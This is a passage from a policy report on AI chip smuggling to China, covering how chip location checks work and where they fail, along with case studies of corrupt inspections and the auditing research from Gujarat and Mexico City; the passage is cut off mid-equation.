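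Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its middle value. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the total smuggled would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and one million at 10%.

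The known cases are also concentrated in two companies, which supply more than four-fifths of the evidence for this half of the model. Super Micro accounts for about 80,000 of the 157,000 chips. Another 50,000 are chips that journalists could not trace at Megaspeed, the Nvidia partner under US investigation, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those went to China. A verdict in one trial could therefore change the estimate noticeably.

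Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. These extremes are unlikely to occur together, so the model's range is narrower. It then adds an estimate for companies that import chips without using these sellers.

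The two methods produce similar estimates, equivalent to about 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. Their agreement makes the estimates slightly more credible, because one method tracks chips leaving the legal market and the other tracks chips arriving in the illegal one.

Different organisations' estimates of chip smuggling are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI based much of its seller model on that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to make its own estimate for 2025. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, the others may have repeated the mistake.

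CNAS modelled two kinds of front company. Small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. Larger ones are real cloud providers that buy directly from server makers or chipmakers, run a data centre, and secretly re-export some of the chips. The second kind is much harder to expose through an inspection, because the inspector will find a working business with many genuine servers.

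Estimates of chip smuggling have also grown. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they tried. Epoch AI's range for 2024 starts at about 66,000 chips, which is near the top of that forecast or above it.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A well-known Cold War case worked almost the other way round, because the sellers were open about the customer's country but lied about the product. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union several large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computerised controllers. The United States and its allies had agreed, through a body called CoCom, to keep such equipment from the Soviet bloc.

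Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a much simpler machine, which the rules allowed. Officials approved the export based on that description, and the real machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. The allies learned about the sale when Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of a trading company that had helped arrange it, wrote to CoCom at the end of 1985. When the ministry asked Toshiba Machine about this, the company denied it, and the ministry at first accepted the denial.

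In 1987, years after the first deliveries, Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later restricted imports from the companies involved. A Japanese court gave the executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine only two million yen, about $16,000. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had started making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

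A location check would have been useless here, since the machines went to the country named on the paperwork. The same is true of any scheme that depends on misdescribing the goods. The closest modern equivalent would be a smuggler declaring a restricted chip as a weaker one, or as "computer components". Attestation could help, because a forged invoice would not change what the chip reported about itself. But a customs officer would have to unpack the server and install it somewhere with power and cooling to read that report, and an officer suspicious enough to do that would probably have seized the shipment already.

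### What on-chip controls would have changed

Supporters of the Chip Security Act use smuggling cases to argue for it. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office, senators pointed to how past smugglers had hidden their activities and called for location verification, while conceding that "no tool is foolproof". The Super Micro allegations are detailed enough to test this argument step by step, assuming that all the servers had working on-chip controls and that the defendants did everything prosecutors allege.

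| Alleged step | Location check | Renewable permit | Off-switch by remote command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1 orders servers with false papers | No effect | No effect, unless the issuer vets buyers better than the seller does | No effect |
| Insiders get compliance holds lifted | No effect | Could stop the sale being useful, if an outside body issues permits | No effect |
| Unmarked boxes travel to China | No effect while the chips are off | No effect while the chips are off | No effect while the chips are off |
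| Customers in China run the chips | Exposes it afterwards | Stops it at the next renewal, if the issuer finds out or demands proof of location | Stops it, if someone sends the command and the chip receives it |
| Company-1 shows dummies to inspectors | Exposes it | Exposes it, if renewal requires an answer from each chip | No effect |

The dummy servers are the clearest case in which a location check would have worked. Someone with a hair dryer can move a serial number label, but not the secret key inside a chip, and a dummy has no chip to answer a ping. Company-1 would have needed the real chips, or keys taken from them, to keep up the pretence. How well a check works against a more determined owner depends on its accuracy and security.

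The check would still have come too late for the first shipments. If each chip had to respond once a month, servers that left for China in mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June, about two months before the August audit. The $510 million of servers would already have been gone, but Super Micro could have refused Company-1's next order. Tavenner similarly describes the benefits as leads for investigators and extra costs for smugglers. Someone would also have had to act on the missing responses. If that job had belonged to the people who were allegedly getting holds lifted, they might have blamed the missing responses on a delay in connecting the new data centre.

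Who receives the results therefore matters as much as how often the chips report. A Super Micro executive could not have suppressed an alert that also went to Nvidia or BIS. Similarly, Liaw and Chang could allegedly influence their own company's compliance staff, but they would have had no authority over a permit issuer outside the company. They would have had to deceive it, as any outsider would.

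Permits could have done the most to make the chips worthless in China, but only if the issuer knew where the chips were. If it had required proof of each chip's location before renewal, the diverted chips would have been cut off within one permit period. But an issuer that relied on leases and audit reports might have renewed every permit, because Company-1 allegedly had false leases and warehouses full of dummies ready for such checks. Smugglers would then have run their chips on valid permits, while the issuer's records showed a customer in Southeast Asia.

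A remote off-switch would have required someone who knew which chips to switch off and a connection to those chips, and both were missing in 2025. Nvidia already imposes a milder sanction by refusing service and support for diverted systems, and it calls diversion "a losing proposition across the board", according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The volume of smuggling suggests that many customers in China manage well enough without Nvidia's help.

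Janford Realtor bought its chips inside the United States, but the Chip Security Act covers exported chips. If chipmakers put the mechanism only in chips they knew were for export, a front company in Florida could buy chips without it. Putting it in every chip would close that gap, but it would also mean monitoring American customers. The Thai orders didn't need an on-chip control, because the seller and the chipmaker had already asked who the customer was.

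A front company with a real data centre would be harder to catch than Company-1. Most of its chips would pass a location check, and it could explain those that didn't respond as broken, in storage or waiting for installation. The check would at least identify exactly which chips were missing, whereas an inspector walking past thousands of working servers might not notice a shortfall. The company could also leave every chip in place and rent the computing power to customers in China. All the chips would then pass their location checks, and no problem would be visible when the company's permits came up for renewal.

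## What location checks catch and what they miss

A location check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case because a dummy can't answer a signal. Results from real chips are harder to interpret. A chip may answer late because the local network is slow or because it is in Shenzhen, and it may stop answering because it has broken down or because someone has sold it. Physics limits what an owner can fake, but a person still has to interpret unclear results.

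### What a ping proves

The trusted server that sends a ping is called a "landmark". Each ping contains a new random number for the chip to sign, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance, and no other machine can answer without the chip's secret key.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses this speed to calculate the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server:

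*D* = 200 × *T*

Here *D* is the distance in kilometres and *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The server measures the round trip, so it halves the result. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, *T* is 5 and the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer. An extra 40 milliseconds raises the limit in this example to 5,000 km. But the owner can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows, so they can't prove that a chip in Shenzhen is in Kuala Lumpur. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a long delay could make the range of possible locations cover the entire globe, which would itself look suspicious.

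A quick answer is therefore good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one is hardly evidence. Smugglers have no reason to let a chip in Shenzhen answer a nearby server quickly, so the regulator will rarely see a report that a chip is in China and will usually see only that it has failed to prove it is somewhere else.

How quickly a chip must respond to prove its location depends on the distance to the place being ruled out. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so any round trip under 18 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out China. Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, which reduces the limit to 6 milliseconds. To show that a chip is in the Polish city of Gdansk and not in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 km away, the response must arrive within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign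 it.

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York might go through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. A detour like this leaves the calculated limit correct but less useful.

Regulators also have to choose how strict to be. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a radio link could beat a limit based on signal speed in fibre. A regulator could base the limit on the higher speed, which nobody can beat, but then a chip in Seoul would have to respond within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Many chips that are where their owners say they are would fail. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS thought such failures might happen in more than half of cases, though better calibration could reduce them.

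A looser rule would leave room for cheating. Suppose ordinary traffic in some region covers only 100 km per millisecond, so the regulator accepts a 10-millisecond round trip as proof that a chip is within 500 km. An owner who leased "dark fibre" (unused cable that carries no one else's traffic) could keep the chip almost 1,000 km away and still meet the time limit. More landmark servers would help, because a chip at its declared location would have one nearby and the regulator could set a stricter limit.

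These checks depend on the chip's key staying secret. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. The owner could then run the chip in Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur used the key to answer every ping. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests.

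An attacker could also target the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify the travel times directly. They expect chipmakers to set up the landmarks, so an attacker might only need to bribe an administrator at a chipmaker or exploit a careless one.

### How CSET compared the methods

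In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to find out where exported chips are. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner. They compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings

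Of the location checks assessed, only physical inspections and pings were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Security concerns ruled out many location methods, including GPS. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, far better than a ping, but IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake its signals for about $200. Satellite signals also have trouble reaching chips inside a data centre. Another researcher spent less than $120 to fool a method that used nearby networks.

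The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that had qualified, pings and physical inspections. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. But Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations", and he wanted inspectors available to follow up suspicious results. A prosecutor would also need to know who had moved a missing chip, not just that it was missing.

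The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. Feldgoise said the exact amount of smuggling that location checks would deter is "unknowable".

Mail-in inspections fell short on security in the CSET study, but Avellar and Grunewald rate a version of them as highly effective. In their version, a regulator would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had secretly sold a fifth of its chips, ten random requests would have an 89% chance of including at least one missing chip.

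Avellar and Grunewald accept that an owner might send a replica or move a serial number between chips, so embassy staff would need training to recognise fakes. The 48-hour deadline may also be too long, since an owner could have time to fly a single chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in a suitcase. This would be much harder if the regulator asked for 50 chips at once.

### Who registers the chip

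A regulator can't notice a chip is missing unless it knows the chip should be there. BIS has records of chip quantities and buyers from export licence applications and shipping declarations. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these show how many chips have gone to a customer over time, not how many the customer has now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres in one special approval programme must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

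CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require a notification whenever someone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. Avellar and Grunewald want a central registry of serial numbers and owners that would ideally cover sales between foreign companies. They warn that some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate enough to make that possible. A reseller in a country that refused to cooperate could sell 1,000 chips without reporting the sale, and the registry would still list their previous owner.

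A false registry entry can also defeat a location check. A ping can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, as the registry states, but not that the company named in the registry controls it. The official who registered the chip may have relied on a false lease.

Phones have had a similar register for years. A mobile network can refuse to connect a phone whose IMEI is on a list of stolen handsets, which works because a phone isn't much use without a network. A GPU in a private data centre can run without connecting to anything that checks a list, so someone has to look for it.

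Chips also can't respond to pings until someone installs them and connects them to a network, so location checks don't cover the journey from the factory to the data centre. Company-1's servers allegedly left for China during that journey. Chipmakers have sometimes paid employees to follow a batch of chips from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse.

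Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American investigators secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. A tracker can follow a shipment while the chips inside are switched off, but investigators have to choose the right shipment beforehand.

A simpler measure would be a deadline for installation. If a company had 60 days after delivery to connect its chips and have them respond to a location check, officials would notice on the 61st day if a shipment had disappeared on the way. But construction often runs late, so officials would receive many requests for more time.

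### Silent, broken and retired chips

A chip that stops responding after a year of successful monthly checks is an obvious lead. IAPS also suggests looking for chips whose response times suddenly change, since someone may have moved them. Either change may have an innocent explanation, such as a new firewall or a different internet route.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 registered chips have to answer a location check once a month, and 1% fail to for innocent reasons. Investigators would then get 1,000 false alerts a month. If smugglers remove another 200 chips, only one alert in six concerns a smuggled chip. Investigators could improve those odds by sorting the alerts by owner, because smuggled chips are likely to disappear together, while broken ones would be spread across many companies.

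The usual excuse would be that the chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If it reported 500 broken chips, an official should ask to see them.

The figure is rough, because 0.45% of 1,056 is only about five chips a year, and another data centre might run its chips harder or cool them less well. The company could exploit this uncertainty by selling 45 working chips a year and reporting them as broken. That would only double its failure rate, which an older batch or a hot building might explain, and it would divert 180 chips over four years.

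Retirement is a better excuse for diverting a large number of chips. When a data centre replaces a generation of chips, thousands may stop responding to location checks within a few weeks, and the owner can truthfully say that it no longer needs them. Old chips remain valuable to buyers who can't lawfully get new ones. Someone has to either accept a scrap dealer's certificate that the chips were destroyed or insist on seeing it done. A clerk who has received 50 honest certificates that week may not look closely enough at the next one to notice that it is false.

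### Who follows up an alert

Pings don't stop a diverted chip, and existing methods leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. *5G CATS* (2026) therefore proposes a location system using 5G mobile networks that would build enforcement into the hardware with a dedicated security chip.

The Chip Security Act would make companies responsible for reporting possible diversion to the authorities, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill. A company would therefore have to decide when to treat a good customer's unresponsive chips as suspicious. Asking the customer first would give an honest one a chance to fix the problem, at the risk of warning a dishonest one.

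Avellar and Grunewald describe one procedure in which BIS would periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start the pings themselves. A suspect could then choose a convenient moment, or claim to have missed the request. Automatic pings would avoid this.

BIS may struggle to deal with the results, because it has little money and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not completely close the gap. They suggest using pings as a first check, video when something looks wrong, and visits for the most serious cases. AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre, so an auditor could test the feed by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

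Switching off every chip that failed a check would save investigators a lot of work, but it would also shut down the chips of honest owners with slow connections, especially if the failure rate were anywhere near the one IAPS feared. Both honest owners and smugglers would then ask for exceptions.

### Tracking as a source of leads

Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location tracking isn't feasible at scale and that owners could easily disable pings or route them through other computers. Hoefer also expects honest American companies to bear most of the cost while experienced smugglers carry on.

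The feasibility objection is weaker now that Nvidia runs its own monitoring tool. Routing a ping through another computer usually adds delay, so it doesn't help a smuggler much. Disabling the ping is easy, but then the chip stops responding and the owner has to explain why. Hoefer has a stronger point about false alarms, which would take up the time of honest companies as well as BIS.

Hoefer also worries that a tracking system would be a target for hackers and reveal sensitive locations. Supporters reply that pings reveal very little. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that chip operators already collect more detailed data, including each GPU's temperature and power consumption. That is a good answer for commercial customers, but a foreign military would probably still object to an American company knowing roughly where its chips were.

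Most supporters of location verification don't promise that it will stop smuggling. AI Frontiers says that it "isn't a silver bullet" but could direct a short-staffed regulator towards the right companies. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method can be useful even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

The known smuggling cases support the more modest claim that location pings are a source of leads. Prosecutors describe smugglers who used hair dryers and fake leases. They had no reason to learn how to extract a key from a chip, because nobody was checking for one. Pings would probably have caught several of them. Some would have adapted, but they would have needed expensive laboratory work, a corrupt administrator or a better excuse for missing chips. A government that used pings to justify selling many more chips to risky customers would be relying on them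 for much more than leads.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Makers of machine tools have already tried a stronger control. Japan and the United States restrict exports of computer-controlled machine tools because they can cut metal precisely enough to make parts for nuclear weapons. A manufacturer can check its first customer, but that customer may resell the machine.

Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting exported machines with relocation detectors in 2001, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese manufacturer, later put them in all its new machines. After each move, a Mazak machine won't restart until the owner enters a new code from the company. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that the head of Mazak's American business expected some customers to be reluctant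 to buy machines with the detectors.

Mori Seiki, another Japanese manufacturer, used a similar lock. Moody's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* relays an online discussion started by the owner of one of its milling machines. The owner had found that any movement would trigger GPS and motion sensors, which would shut the machine down until the manufacturer supplied a code. According to the same account, manufacturers also used the technology to help repossess machines from customers who had stopped paying.

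These locks have an advantage over pings because a stolen or resold machine stops by default, even if nobody notices it is missing. But a motion detector can't distinguish a move across the workshop from a move to another country, so whoever issues the code has to judge which happened. That person could be deceived or bribed, like the phone companies' employees.

There is little evidence of how well the locks have worked. DMG Mori, which now includes Mori Seiki, stopped doing business in Russia in 2022 and says it is expanding its use of devices against unauthorised relocation. But *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (Grothe, 2024) reported that people there still seemed to be buying and selling its machines. In July 2025 a Russian dealer offered a banned Japanese machine to OKBM Afrikantov, which makes nuclear reactors for Russian ships, according to UNITED24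 Media's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia’s War Machine*.

No one appears to have documented how a buyer in Russia or China got past a relocation lock. The machines on sale in Russia may have been too old to have one, or someone may have obtained a code or replaced the control system. A dealer presumably wouldn't offer an expensive machine to a nuclear company without expecting it to run, which is a reason to doubt that the locks have stopped sales in Russia. But the offer doesn't show that anyone has broken a lock.

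### Renting chips over the internet

A location check doesn't detect a customer in China who rents chips abroad over the internet, because the chips never have to move. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was providing cloud services to an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Renting chips abroad is not necessarily evasion. Export controls have traditionally covered shipments of goods, and a company that rents a chip in another country doesn't import it. BIS changed the legal position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals as contestable.

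Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided more than that have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

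A Chinese company can therefore rent a few hundred H100s without triggering this rule, and an operator with a licence can provide more. Hiding a customer's Chinese parent company so that a larger rental seems to need no licence would be evasion. A front company could do this by renting the chips in its own name and passing on the login details.

Other arrangements are harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, 7,000 in total. Each rental is below the threshold, but the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and work as a unified whole. An official might have to study network diagrams and contracts to decide whether the ten sites are linked.

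BIS will have to answer such questions about a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its own announcement (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen others write a BIS rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Singapore is studying the details, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, thinks the rule could end the region's data-centre boom.

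The rule is too new for anyone to know how often operators or customers will try to evade it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, and comparing a customer's declared use with its actual business. For instance, auditors would have reason to question a small advertising agency that rents 5,000 GPUs. They would need access to contracts and billing records, and they would still have to find out who owned the agency.

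## Inspectors, auditors and sales reviewers who approve what they should refuse

A chip can sign a reliable record of where it is and how much work it has done, but that record can't show who really owns the company renting the chip, or whether a data centre has enough electricity for the servers it has ordered. Someone has to read the lease, ask about the power supply and walk round the building. This is an old problem. *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter in Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents by attaching a sealed counter to each engine, but still needed inspectors to read the counters. The chapter concludes that even encrypted prepayment meters have not removed the need for "good old-fashioned audit". A crooked firm can buy its own meters and vending station, install the meters in a housing estate and collect the tenants'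 money.

The people best placed to check a sale often gain from it. A salesperson who finds a problem with a customer loses the order, and an auditor who reports one may lose the customer's business next year. These incentives can make both less careful even without a bribe, and a sale that should be refused may go through because someone accepted a lease without phoning the landlord.

### The site visit in Taiwan

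On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, most of which had gone to China. The defendants include Chang, a distribution manager in Nvidia's Taiwan office, and two sales managers from Super Micro's Taiwan branch. (Chang is not the Super Micro manager with the same surname in the American case.) The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

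According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer of these servers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, provide documents about who would use them and for what, and not resell them. If the buyer wanted more than eight, sales staff and technicians from Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site.

Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers, got onto the whitelist, though prosecutors have not disclosed how. It then ordered 130 servers through Albatron, a Super Micro distributor. It claimed it would run them in a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom, another Taiwanese company. Prosecutors allege it always meant to resell them.

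Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and prosecutors say the defendants knew this. The Next Web reports that Chang and one of the Super Micro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. Chang allegedly told Nvidia that the inspection was complete and asked it to approve the order. Super Micro then agreed to the sale. Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, according to the Associated Press story *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026).

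Flying Tiger received two servers at first, then 64, then another 64. The first 66 reached Chinese buyers, 50 of them through Indonesia and 16 directly. Eight servers from the last batch went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in the other 56, supposedly bound for a company in Japan, and stopped them. The head of Flying Tiger, whom the authorities were still looking for in August, allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers that got through, or about $286,000 a server. The two Super Micro managers allegedly agreed to share the proceeds of one sale.

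Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight defendants with forgery and breach of trust. The ninth faces charges over money that allegedly went missing from Albatron. Two defendants have confessed to all the charges against them, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), and prosecutors want prison sentences of up to five years for the other seven, against whom the allegations remain unproven.

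Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". Super Micro said that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, and that it would keep improving its compliance programme. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing. They described the companies' internal controls as "rigorous" and said the defendants were fully aware of them.

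If the allegations are true, the inspection failed because two of the people who ran it wanted the sale to go through. Their colleagues could see a real data centre but could not tell from the racks how much of it Flying Tiger had leased. Asking Chief Telecom might not have helped, since one of its project managers is also a defendant. An inspector with no connection to the deal could have asked Chief Telecom's senior managers to confirm the lease and the power supply in writing. Customs officers, who had nothing to gain from the sale, stopped some of the servers.

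Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, points out that prosecutors allege false paperwork but no technical breach. As in the American case, on-chip controls would have come too late for the first deliveries. But Super Micro could have withheld the last 64 servers until those controls confirmed that the first 66 were at Chief Telecom.

A buyer could also avoid inspection under the eight-server threshold by ordering eight servers at a time, but getting 130 would take 17 orders, and somebody might notice. With an inspector's help, the buyer could place one large order instead.

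The Next Web reported that Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist. Nvidia therefore has fewer companies to watch, but an employee could still vouch falsely for one that remains.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Taiwan case shows how an inspection can fail, but not how often inspectors with a conflict of interest approve things they shouldn't. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

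Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent the regulator an annual report. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Under the rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge so little because they often didn't take all the measurements.

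The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, and lasted two years. The researchers chose 233 factories at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
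- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

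Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories' readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' own readings were above it. Auditors tended to invent figures just below the limit, presumably because a very low figure might have looked odd.

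Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

Factories responded to the new system by polluting less, and six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between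 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. For instance, backchecks would do less good if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

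Inspectors who count chips would have the same conflict of interest if cloud companies could choose and pay them. In one respect, backchecks should work even better for chips. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest backchecker may get different results. But the number of chips in a data centre should change only if somebody moves them, and the owner should be able to explain any move.

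Having only a few large buyers is a problem if inspectors backcheck only a random sample. If each site had a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who lied about 15 factories would have about a 96% chance of a backcheck at one or more of them. An inspector who accepted one big bribe to lie about a single data centre would face only a 20% chance. Under the bribery condition described earlier, an inspector with $1 million to lose would be tempted by any bribe above $250,000. Flying Tiger's head allegedly made more than 80 times that amount.

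But there are so few large data centres that a regulator could afford to send a second inspector to all of them. If the second inspector took no bribe and raised the chance of detection to 90%, the smallest tempting bribe would be $9 million, more than two-fifths of what Flying Tiger's head allegedly made.

Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the study, so the owners knew an unfavorable report could hurt them. An honest report about missing chips would have much less effect if the seller could ship the next order anyway.

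### Emission tests in Mexico City

In Mexico City, the government automated the measurement of car emissions. Car owners had to pass a test twice a year, and in 2003 they could choose among 80 licensed centres in the Federal District, nearly all of them private. A computer read the exhaust directly, so the technician couldn't type in a false result, but the technician still typed in the car's details.

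A technician who had taken a bribe could test a clean car, known as a donor, and enter the registration details of a dirty one, so that the reading was genuine but came from the wrong car. In 2002, undercover newspaper reporters took a car that should have failed to seven centres, and six sold them a certificate for an extra $5 to $40.

Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of car owners paid bribes of about $20 to evade the emissions test. The bribes were unrecorded, so the estimate relies on patterns in the test results. Two readings from the same car are usually more alike than readings from two different cars. If technicians are testing a donor car in place of customers' cars, some consecutive readings will be unusually similar, even when the registration details describe very different vehicles.

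In an earlier working paper, Oliva (2012) tested for this with an equation that can be written in simplified form as

*r*<sub>t</sub> = *γr*<sub>t−1</sub> + *βx*<sub>t</sub> + *ν*<sub>t</sub>

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is one car's emissions reading and *r*<sub>t−1</sub> is the reading of the car tested just before it on the same equipment. The term *x*<sub>t</sub> covers other factors that affect emissions, such as the car's age, make and engine size, and *ν*<sub>t</sub> is the unexplained remainder. If every test is honest, *γ* should be about zero, because one car's emissions don't help predict the next car's after accounting for *x*<sub>t</sub>. At 63 of the 80 centres, consecutive readings were related closely enough to suggest cheating.

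This identified suspicious centres but not individual cheats. Oliva therefore used the centres with the least evidence of cheating to estimate how likely each kind of car was to pass an honest test. At the other centres, more cars passed than these estimates predicted.

A model of owners' choices then turned the extra passes into an estimate of bribery. Leaving aside chance events, an owner in the model prefers to pay a bribe *b* when

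*b* < (1 − *P*)*V*

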